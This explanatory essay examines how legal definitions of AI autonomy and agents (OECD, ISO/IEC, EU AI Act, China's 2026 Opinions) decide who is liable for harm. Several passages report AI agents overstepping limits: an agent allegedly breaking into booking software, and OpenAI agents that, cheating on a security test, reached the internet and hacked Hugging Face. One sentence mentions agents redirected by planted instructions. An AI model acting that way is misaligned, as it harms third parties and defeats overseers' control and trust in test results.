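# How legal definitions of autonomous AI decide who is responsible

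## How a definition assigns responsibility

An autonomous AI system is software that pursues an objective with little or no human direction while it works. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an AI agent asked to book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, compares hotels, pays for the flights and may negotiate with the hotel's own agent, all without a human approving each step. Such an agent can harm people other than its user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place from someone who had reserved it.

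An AI agent that causes harm cannot be sued or prosecuted. Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs outside contract, treats AI systems everywhere as objects, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). To hold anyone responsible, a court therefore has to find a person, which in law includes a company or a public body. Who that is depends on the facts, such as who built the system and who was running it, and on legal definitions. A statute may apply only to a "product", or place its duties on a "deployer", or treat the occupant of a car as its driver until the car reaches a stated level of autonomy. Legislatures, standards bodies and the lawyers who draft contracts have worded these definitions differently, so different people can be responsible for the same accident depending on which text applies.

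### The people around a system

Most cases involve some version of the same chain of parties. A model developer trains a general-purpose model on large amounts of data. A system developer builds that model into a working product, often after training it further for a narrower task. A deployer puts the product to use under its own authority. A supervising user watches the system and is supposed to step in when it errs. The chain ends with the injured third party, who may never have heard of the others.

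Real chains are more complicated. The Law Commission imagines a healthcare provider that wants an AI system to help with diagnosis. It hires a contractor, which obtains a model from a developer and adapts it using data that the provider has compiled with help from a specialist data firm. A fifth company writes the surrounding software, and the provider's doctors use the system on patients. If the system misses a tumour, five organisations and a doctor were involved, possibly in several countries. Control over the system and influence on its behaviour are also divided among them. The healthcare provider could switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the data firm may have shaped its behaviour considerably without ever meeting a patient.

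One company can hold several of these positions. A position can also be empty, and with autonomous systems it is usually the supervising user's. When there is a supervising user, the law may expect a lot of them. A radiologist who reads scans with AI owes the patient the same duty as one who reads them unaided, and a professional who exercises no oversight over a system's output is probably careless. This expectation assumes the user can see what the system is doing, but in some commercial tools a single instruction starts a team of sub-agents that act without asking for confirmation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a developer's design hides sub-agents from the user, the user's failure to intervene should not excuse the developer, who could have foreseen it. This is a proposal for how courts should reason, and it gives some reason to doubt rules that only name a human overseer.

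### Duties, liability and promises

The word "responsible" covers three different things in this field.

A company owes a regulatory duty to the public, and an authority enforces it, typically with fines or orders. The authority can act even if nobody was harmed, and a fine does not compensate anyone who was. Under liability, a court orders someone to pay the victim for the damage. A contractual promise binds only the parties who made it. A vendor might promise that its system performs as described, agree to cover a customer's losses, or cap the amount it will pay.

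Companies divide much of the responsibility among themselves by contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, treats contract as the main way firms along the chain will divide the risk, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. But these contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", says the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

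A party can therefore carry one kind of responsibility without the others. A model developer may have regulatory duties under the European Union's AI Act and still owe an injured patient nothing, since the taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses of its model that it could not foresee. By contrast, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service might have to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable step, because a hospital cannot delegate some of its duties to patients. It would then have to pursue the tool's developer for a contribution. A&O Shearman calls the company that builds the application the "squeezed middle", because its customers may hold it liable for more than it can recover from the model developer under its own contract.

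### Negligence and product liability

Two bodies of law do most of the work when a victim has no contract to rely on.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. In English law the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. The standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done.

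The Law Commission considers a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, even though it was designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them and was tested against every applicable standard. Nobody can discover why. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner with the child out of the way. The manufacturer's argument that it could not have foreseen this will probably fail, because the injury only has to be of a generally foreseeable kind, however unlikely, and a machine that moves around the same floor as a baby might hurt the baby somehow. The family could still lose, because the manufacturer was not negligent if it took all reasonable precautions. It is also hard to show that better training or testing would have prevented an injury that no one can explain. The taskforce believes courts can manage some of these problems,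 for instance by drawing inferences in the claimant's favour when the defendant failed to keep records.

Product liability instead makes the producer answer for harm from a defective product, in many countries whether or not the producer was careless. European countries adopted it in the 1980s, partly because producers had become remote from the people who used their goods. One aim was to put the cost on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the danger and insure against it. For the family with the robot, the argument would be about whether the robot was defective, and the manufacturer's diligence would matter much less. According to Axios, a core dispute in the United States is whether companies should answer for their AI agents on this stricter basis or only where they failed to take reasonable precautions.

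### What a definition changes

A definition can move responsibility from one party to another in four ways.

1. It decides whether a law applies at all. Britain's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product, so it reaches the maker of a household robot and not the maker of a chatbot.
2. It names the role that carries a duty. The EU AI Act places obligations on "providers" and "deployers", among others, and a company has to fit one of the Act's roles before it owes anything under it.
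3. It fixes the event at which a role passes to someone else. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, as the European think tank interface summarises it, liability shifts from the human occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle attains a certain level of autonomy.
4. It changes what a victim must prove. Someone hurt by a thing that counts as a "product" may only have to show a defect, where someone hurt by a service would have to show carelessness.

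A single word can have more than one of these effects. Calling something a "product" under the 1987 Act both brings it within the statute and reduces what the claimant must prove, so whether pure software counts as a product matters a great deal to the companies that sell it. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review the point.

Some definitions have almost no effect on who is responsible. The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", with no threshold or list of features. This broad definition is sufficient because the taskforce is describing judge-made law, in which liability does not depend on whether a system qualifies as AI. Courts treat autonomy as one of the facts to weigh when deciding what the defendant should have foreseen or supervised. A statute that attaches duties or penalties to "AI systems", however, has to specify in advance which systems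 it covers.

A government can also rename a term without changing its legal definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in the United States Code: a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans have defined, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Because the definition is the same, no company's duties changed. The law firm Wiley concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026)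 that the order leaves the scope of federal law unchanged.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. If Congress enacted a wider or narrower definition than the present one, who is responsible would also change. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

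### Whether some harms fall on nobody

Lawyers disagree about how large the gaps in existing law are. The taskforce is among the more confident in existing law, calling it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Herbosch (2025) also argues, in *Liability for AI Agents*, that AI disrupts traditional liability law less than people tend to assume.

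*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two North American rulings that support holding companies responsible for what their software does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California let a claim proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Because both disputes involved an identifiable company and software doing roughly the job it was meant to do, the rulings offer little guidance on a system that is no longer under anyone's control.

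Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. We normally hold people responsible for what they control. But when a system acts unpredictably, neither its developer nor the user who instructed it can foresee what it will do. The agent may depart from its instructions because of an error, or because a third party has planted other instructions in something it reads. If neither the developer nor the user had control, the argument goes, society must either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that when a car's brakes fail, we can hold the driver or the manufacturer responsible, whereas an autonomous system may have no human operator.

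In open-source software, volunteers maintain programs that anyone may use and improve. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the rules of six projects and found that four made "the contributor" responsible without providing for a contribution that has no human behind it. When an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, one of the other two, the project could reject it under an existing prohibition. SymPy, one of the four, had no rule for such a case. Little was at stake, but any rule that assigns responsibility to a role fails in the same way when nobody fills that role.

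*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, that sorts AI systems by how risky they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. Under this scheme, someone is responsible for most everyday failures. For example, New York City's chatbot for small businesses told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and the city remains responsible for putting that right. The serious gap in responsibility concerns dangerous systems that nobody controls. Farrar's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The incident is a striking case of lost control, but it is weaker evidence that there would be nobody to sue, since everyone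 knew whose agents they were.

Much of the disagreement is about foreseeability, and the taskforce's statement supports two readings. Pinsent Masons takes it to mean that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman points to the concession that at higher levels of autonomy courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops further. Both can be right, because as a system takes over more of the work, the user has less chance to prevent harm and responsibility shifts towards the developer. Past some point, the system's conduct may be so unlike anything the developer could have expected that the developer is not liable either. Where that point lies depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act that had to be foreseeable. A broad description comes more naturally for a robot near a baby than for an agent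 with access to email, bank accounts and other people's software, where almost any harm could then count as foreseeable. The Law Commission acknowledges this difficulty, writing that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected".

The Commission takes neither side. It considers liability gaps possible, more likely with highly autonomous systems, and hard to identify in advance. It also points out that people already suffer harm for which no one is liable, because not every injury results from a legal wrong. In its view, anyone who finds a gap must still ask whether leaving that loss with the victim defeats the purpose of imposing liability.

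## Standards bodies and China: what "autonomous" and "agent" mean

Legislatures take much of their vocabulary for AI from bodies that cannot make law. One is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. It adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023, partly so that governments writing AI laws could start from the same text. Two others, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish technical standards for industry. They use "autonomy" so differently from the OECD that a product can be autonomous in one vocabulary and not in the other. In May 2026, China's regulators instead defined the agent itself.

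### The OECD: any system that infers

In 2023, the OECD defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD also included in the definition that different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

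Inference is the main test in this definition, and it is easy to meet. The OECD explains that a system infers when it runs an input through a model and computes an output, as a neural network does when it identifies the object in a photograph. A spam filter would qualify. Autonomy has almost no effect on what qualifies, because the definition's second sentence states only that systems differ in autonomy and sets no minimum. A company therefore cannot take a product outside the definition by having an employee approve every output.

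Before 2023, the OECD's definition of an AI system required its objectives to be "human-defined". The OECD dropped that phrase because a language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback, without anyone programming them in. Under the old wording, a developer might have argued that a system with objectives nobody chose was not an AI system. The OECD also stopped describing systems as "designed to operate with varying levels" of autonomy, since readers could take this to mean that one system's autonomy changes over time. The EU AI Act, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), keeps the older wording on autonomy. The unintended reading fits today's agents fairly well, because a user can often change a setting to control how much an agent does without being asked.

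*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper of February 2026 prepared by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, examines what "agent" means. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper reviewed 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, and most definitions of an agent included autonomy. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", which many people use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools where needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period with little supervision. These agents can come from different developers, so a victim may have to consider more companies when working out who is responsible.

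The paper also describes four levels of "action autonomy". At the first level, the system recommends and a human decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. The step from the second level to the third is probably the important one for liability, because the system will then act even if the human is away and never sees the proposal.

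### ISO and IEC: a system that can change its own goals

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", which is close to the OECD's older definition. A note adds that AI systems operate with "varying levels of automation", where the OECD uses the word "autonomy". The standard calls a process automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. A system is autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system constrained by any of these is "heteronomous".

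The standard's table of these levels starts with no automation, where the operator controls everything. The next levels are assistance, partial automation, conditional automation (an outside party stands ready to take over) and high automation. At full automation, the system carries out its entire mission without intervention. Autonomy is the level above that. Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" for what ISO and IEC call full automation, and they call a system that rewrites its own goals "the domain of science fiction".

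They wrote that in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Whether those agents met the ISO/IEC definition is arguable. The agents kept their goal of doing well on a security test, but pursued it where nobody intended them to operate. A claimant's lawyer could call that modifying the "intended domain of use". OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents had left their intended domain without changing it.

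The Bavarian research institute bidt points out in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems* that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others, which treat the system's goal as given. One of these is in an older framework for unmanned systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. It describes autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)", or by another system.

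The EU's machinery regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed. That could easily be the moment of the accident. A court would probably look at how the manufacturer designed the machine and disregard the failure, but the wording still allows the argument that the machine was no longer autonomous.

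### One email agent under both definitions

Suppose an insurance broker uses an agent to answer customers' email. The agent reads each message, looks up the customer's file, writes a reply and sends it without anyone's approval. One day it sends a customer's medical details to a stranger.

In the OECD's terms, this is an AI system, since it infers a reply from each message and its outputs affect a virtual environment. It is also an AI agent with high action autonomy, though it is not agentic AI unless several agents share the work. ISO and IEC would also call it an AI agent, which they define as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts "to achieve its goals". But they would not call it autonomous, because the broker set the goal and the agent cannot replace it. They would call it fully automated if answering email is its whole mission.

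The ISO/IEC definition of an agent is much easier to meet than its definition of autonomy. An out-of-office reply arguably counts as an agent because it detects a message and responds to it, but it would probably fail the OECD's test of inference.

Which definition of "autonomous" favours a business depends on what the clause containing the word does. If a statute imposed duties on users of "autonomous AI agents" without defining the term, the broker would argue for the narrow ISO/IEC sense, under which it has no autonomous agent and therefore no duties. If the broker's contract with its software vendor excluded the vendor's liability for "autonomous operation", the vendor would want the broad sense and the broker would again want the narrow one.

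### Five roles for the user

While the OECD and ISO/IEC definitions describe the machine, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is separate from the agent's capability. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

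Their five levels are named after the user's role. The right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions, since they wrote about design, not liability.

| Role | What the user can do | Who could have prevented a harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the whole task; the agent acts only when the user asks or agrees | Mostly the user |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the plan, does part of the work and can take over at any time | The user, for work they could follow; the developer, for errors the user had no reason to notice |
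| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | The user, if the agent consulted them in time; otherwise the developer, who designed when it asks |
| 4. Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | The user, for actions the agent put to them; the developer, for those it did not |
| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs and can shut the agent down | The developer and whoever chose to deploy the agent; the user only if the harm was slow enough to notice |

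The broker's agent is at the fifth level. The broker could move it to the fourth by having a clerk approve every reply that contains medical information. The clerk could then, in principle, have prevented the disclosure, but a clerk who approves hundreds of replies a day will miss some, and Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level. The agent may also fail to identify which replies are consequential, and the clerk would then never see them.

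Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that can earn money on its own is about as risky as one that needs a single click from its user first. An approval button can therefore expose the clerk to blame without making anyone much safer. To decide who could realistically have caught the error, a court would have to ask how many approvals the job involved and what the screen showed, both of which were decided by the employer and the developer.

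The paper's claim that autonomy is a design decision may be its most useful part for a claimant. A developer that says a capable agent inevitably acts alone has to explain why it did not build the same agent to ask for approval first. This argument has limits, because customers pay for agents that do not interrupt them, and the deployer often turns the approvals off.

Feng and colleagues also use "user" to mean whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If one agent approves another's actions, the system has an approver but no human who could have stopped it. The same problem arises with the hidden sub-agents discussed in *Operational Agency*.

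The numbers on different scales also do not correspond. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and asks for a single approval before it sends its results. The agent is at the fourth of these five levels, but the OECD would place that final action at the second-lowest of its own four levels, because a human has to approve it. The levels for driving automation follow yet another scheme. A contract that refers to "level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale therefore leaves the degree of autonomy largely undefined.

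Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. If regulators adopted this, courts could use the certificate as a record of how much control the developer had left to the user.

### China defines the agent

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the central authorities for economic planning and for industry issued the Implementation Opinions. They define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The definition includes autonomy but does not set out degrees of it, and it does not mention goals. The broker's agent would meet this definition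 unless looking up a file does not count as "memory".

Chinese has two families of words for such systems, as DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains. *Dàilǐ* means a representative or proxy, while *zhìnéngtǐ* means an intelligent entity. The authorities chose *zhìnéngtǐ*, which does not carry the English word's suggestion that an agent acts for somebody else. That relationship comes back, however, in the document's sixth item, which sorts decisions by who may take them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the whole text. The three classes are:

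- decisions reserved exclusively for the user;
- decisions the agent may take with the user's authorisation;
- decisions the agent may take autonomously.

Even in the last class, users keep the right to know what the agent does and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it. Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

The item does not assign any specific decision to a class. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves to product designers, including whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers on its own. The last question is decisive for the broker. If replying to customers needs authorisation, an agent that replies without it has exceeded its authority, and the broker has a good case against the agent's supplier. If replying is an autonomous decision, the broker still had the final say and did not use it.

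The text gives more support to reading this right as a protection for users than as a way to make them answerable. It appears under the heading "Clarifying Product Principles", which suggests a requirement for how companies build agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks that prompted the document. On this reading, a developer would have to give users a working way to overrule the agent. An agent that sends email, for example, would need to delay sending, because the user can't make a final decision about a message that has already gone.

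But a supplier could also use the right to decide to blame the user, by telling a court that the user had the last word and let the action stand. The thirteenth item of the Opinions makes this more likely because it encourages platforms and service providers to set out each side's rights and responsibilities in user agreements, which the suppliers write. The Opinions call for these agreements to be "fair and reasonable", but the provisions on decisions and user agreements do not specify who pays when an authorised action causes harm. A user who only has an observer's off-switch would be in the worst position, because they could hardly exercise the final authority they have in principle.

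The Opinions are a policy document, and much of their language directs officials to "explore", "encourage" or "support" something, so a victim could not easily base a claim on them alone. They are firmer on sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide how far companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. They also support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. Everyday entertainment and office software is subject to self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The broker's agent might fall under this lighter regime or, if regulators treat insurance as sensitive, the stricter one. Chinese law already covers many agents because, as DigiChina notes, its rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI apply whatever a company calls its product.

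The authorities want to explore registration platforms that would record an agent's developer, and traceable records of what agents do in important settings. These smaller proposals might do more for victims than the right of final decision, because someone harmed by an unknown agent needs both kinds of record before suing anyone.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses organisations more than individual users. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to decide when a human must approve its actions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is also voluntary. Its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989, and keeps the OECD's phrase "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the Singaporean and American frameworks with others from four continents,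 argues that, for structural reasons, legal frameworks have fallen behind how agents technically work.

### How a voluntary definition acquires legal force

Nobody has to obey the OECD or ISO. Their definitions can still decide a case, and there are three main ways this happens.

A legislature can copy the text into a statute. The definition of artificial intelligence in the United States Code, on which President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order relies, matches the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. Those words now bind as American law, and the OECD's later changes don't affect them. Congress's version still refers to "human-defined objectives". A defendant could try to use that phrase, although a user's instruction to an agent would normally supply such an objective. A contract that cites a standard by number can have the opposite problem, because the standard's definitions may change.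 ISO and IEC have been revising 22989, and the draft *Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms for generative AI. Unless the contract names an edition, the parties may disagree about which definition they accepted.

A statute can also attach a presumption of conformity to a standard. In EU product law, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write detailed standards for a law's general requirements. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets those requirements. An authority can rebut the presumption, and an injured person can still sue, since meeting a regulatory duty does not by itself settle a claim for compensation.

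The standards for the AI Act were still drafts in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues found that neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category. The draft on risk management does require a provider to consider the system's level of autonomy. The broker's agent has a high level of autonomy as the EU uses the word, so its provider would have to address the risks. A provider that used the ISO/IEC meaning instead could record that the system had no autonomy.

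The third way needs no legislation. In a negligence case, lawyers on both sides will cite published standards as evidence of what reasonable care required. Following a standard helps the defendant but does not guarantee success, and ignoring one weakens the defence. This is why it mattered that the manufacturer of the Law Commission's household robot had tested it against every applicable standard. A court will usually give more weight to a widely adopted industry standard than to an academic scale or a working paper.

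A terminology standard is weak evidence of care because it contains no precautions. ISO/IEC 22989 will mostly reach the courts through other standards that borrow its terms. In the broker's case, the customer would do better to rely on guidance that recommends human approval for sensitive messages. If nobody can find a fault in the programming, bidt suggests that the negligence may lie in the decision to put a system on the market without being able to justify the claim that it was dependable enough.

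## The EU AI Act: AI systems, providers, deployers and human overseers

The European Union took most of its definition of an AI system from the OECD, so nearly every AI agent falls under the EU AI Act. That alone brings few duties. The demanding duties depend on the use for which a provider sells a system and have little to do with its autonomy. An agent that answers customers' email without supervision may bring fewer duties than a program that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter to consider.

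### Seven elements and a low bar for autonomy

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on a physical or virtual environment. All seven also appear in the OECD's definition, but the Commission adds detail. Quantum computers and biological systems count as machines if they can compute. Adaptiveness is the ability to learn during use, but under the Act a system only "may" have it, so a system without it can also qualify. Inference can use machine learning or reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. A recommendation that takes effect automatically counts as a decision.

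A system does not need to show every element of the definition during both development and use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" excludes little more software than the OECD's wording. According to a recital to the Act, an AI system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes this to rule out only systems that work entirely under manual control. A system that needs a person to type in every input is still autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. A translation program that does nothing until someone pastes in a sentence therefore qualifies, and the insurance broker's email agent qualifies easily.

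The definition's reference to objectives matters for agents because the Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with some tasks. The provider sets the intended purpose in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. An agent can pursue its objective well outside that purpose, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face to do well on a test. It is still an AI system when it does this, but the Act's most important classification depends on the purpose the provider wrote down.

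### What falls outside the definition

The Commission does not count several kinds of software as AI systems because they infer too little or not at all. It excludes basic data processing, such as a database that lists everyone who bought a product last month or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything. It also excludes chess programs that search for moves using fixed rules to evaluate each position, and very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. The Commission also excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as a machine learning model that makes a traditional weather simulation run faster.

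A program can therefore act alone and still not be an AI system. A script that pays every invoice under €500 overnight, unsupervised, only carries out rules that people wrote. If it pays the wrong supplier, ordinary law applies and the AI Act does not. If an agent that reads each invoice with a language model made the same mistake, an AI system would be involved.

Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, argues that the Commission's guidelines make an opaque definition of "AI system" more confusing. Most programs run without human intervention once written, so the test of autonomy hardly separates AI from a word processor. All programs use logic, so "logic-based approaches" is a poor marker of AI, and many AI tools only solve optimisation problems. Linklaters also sees no principled reason for the Commission to treat long-established use as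 a sign that a system is only basic data processing.

Critics could also point to how the guidelines treat search and optimisation. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software an AI system, but about a page later they exclude the chess program, which works by searching, and a group of optimisation systems. A company with a borderline product could find support for either classification.

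Linklaters nevertheless doubts that the unclear boundary matters much in practice, because the uses that the Act regulates heavily tend to need technology that is clearly AI. This is convincing for agents, since anything that runs on a large language model clearly meets the definition, but less convincing for lending. The Commission mentions logistic regression, a statistical method, among the established techniques outside the definition. A bank that scores borrowers this way could argue that it has no AI system and therefore no duties under the Act, although it would have the full set of duties if it used a neural network that rejected the same borrowers.

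### Agents have no category of their own

The Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a published answer for companies, takes the position that the Act doesn't need to. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and, because it has some kind of interface, is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

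According to Nannini and colleagues, responsibility is divided when an agent is built on another company's model, because the Act regulates the model and the agent separately and each has its own provider. In the broker's case, one company trained the language model, a second built the email agent on it, and the broker is the deployer. The model's provider has duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models whatever anyone builds with the model. The agent's provider has the full duties for AI systems only if the agent is high-risk.

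Some rules apply to the broker's agent even if it isn't high-risk. Nobody may sell or use a system that manipulates people in certain harmful ways, and the Commission thinks compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of an agent that talks to people has also had to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule would have kept the customer's medical details from reaching a stranger. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, and that law applies to the disclosure.

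Autonomy matters more in the rules for models. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable models and those with a comparable impact. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The Commission says that a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive in those designations.

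The provider of such a model must assess and reduce society-wide risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a provider following the code must always examine four risks: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The provider must also test how the model behaves inside a larger system with tools, since answers to single questions reveal little about an agent. These duties fall on the company that trained the model. The company that turns the model into an agent chooses its tools and permissions, but has no equivalent duties unless its own product is high-risk.

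### High risk depends on purpose

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a machine or a medical device. The second is when the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list includes screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance.

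The provider classifies its own system before selling it, and national authorities can check the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, address three questions that matter for AI agents.

According to the Commission, having a human in the process does not lower an AI system's risk classification, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants cannot avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a recruiter to confirm each ranking. The Act exempts systems from those rules if they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or if they only improve something a human has already finished. The human's role can help to show that a system's task is that limited. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

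Another question is how to treat several agents that work together. The Commission would assess them as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose the broker sells health insurance using three agents. One extracts facts from a customer's medical questionnaire, another estimates the risk, and a third writes an offer with a price. The first agent might be exempt if it worked alone, because its task is preparatory. But together the three set the price of an individual's health insurance, so the whole arrangement is high-risk. An agent that only books the customer's appointments would stay outside that system if the broker could genuinely separate it from the rest. This approach stops a company from avoiding the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. It doesn't settle who the provider of the combination is if the broker bought the agents from three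 companies. That depends on the Act's rules for changing roles.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that, before the European Commission's draft, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing a different purpose. Under the draft, the Commission would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting job applications. The provider of a general office agent would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements or clearly exclude those uses in everything it publishes. Most providers will probably exclude them. A customer who then uses the agent for hiring anyway risks taking on the provider's duties.

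The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when they are final. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year. A company may depart from the guidelines, but it would then have to justify its own interpretation to an authority that probably starts from the Commission's.

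The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened a duty for providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

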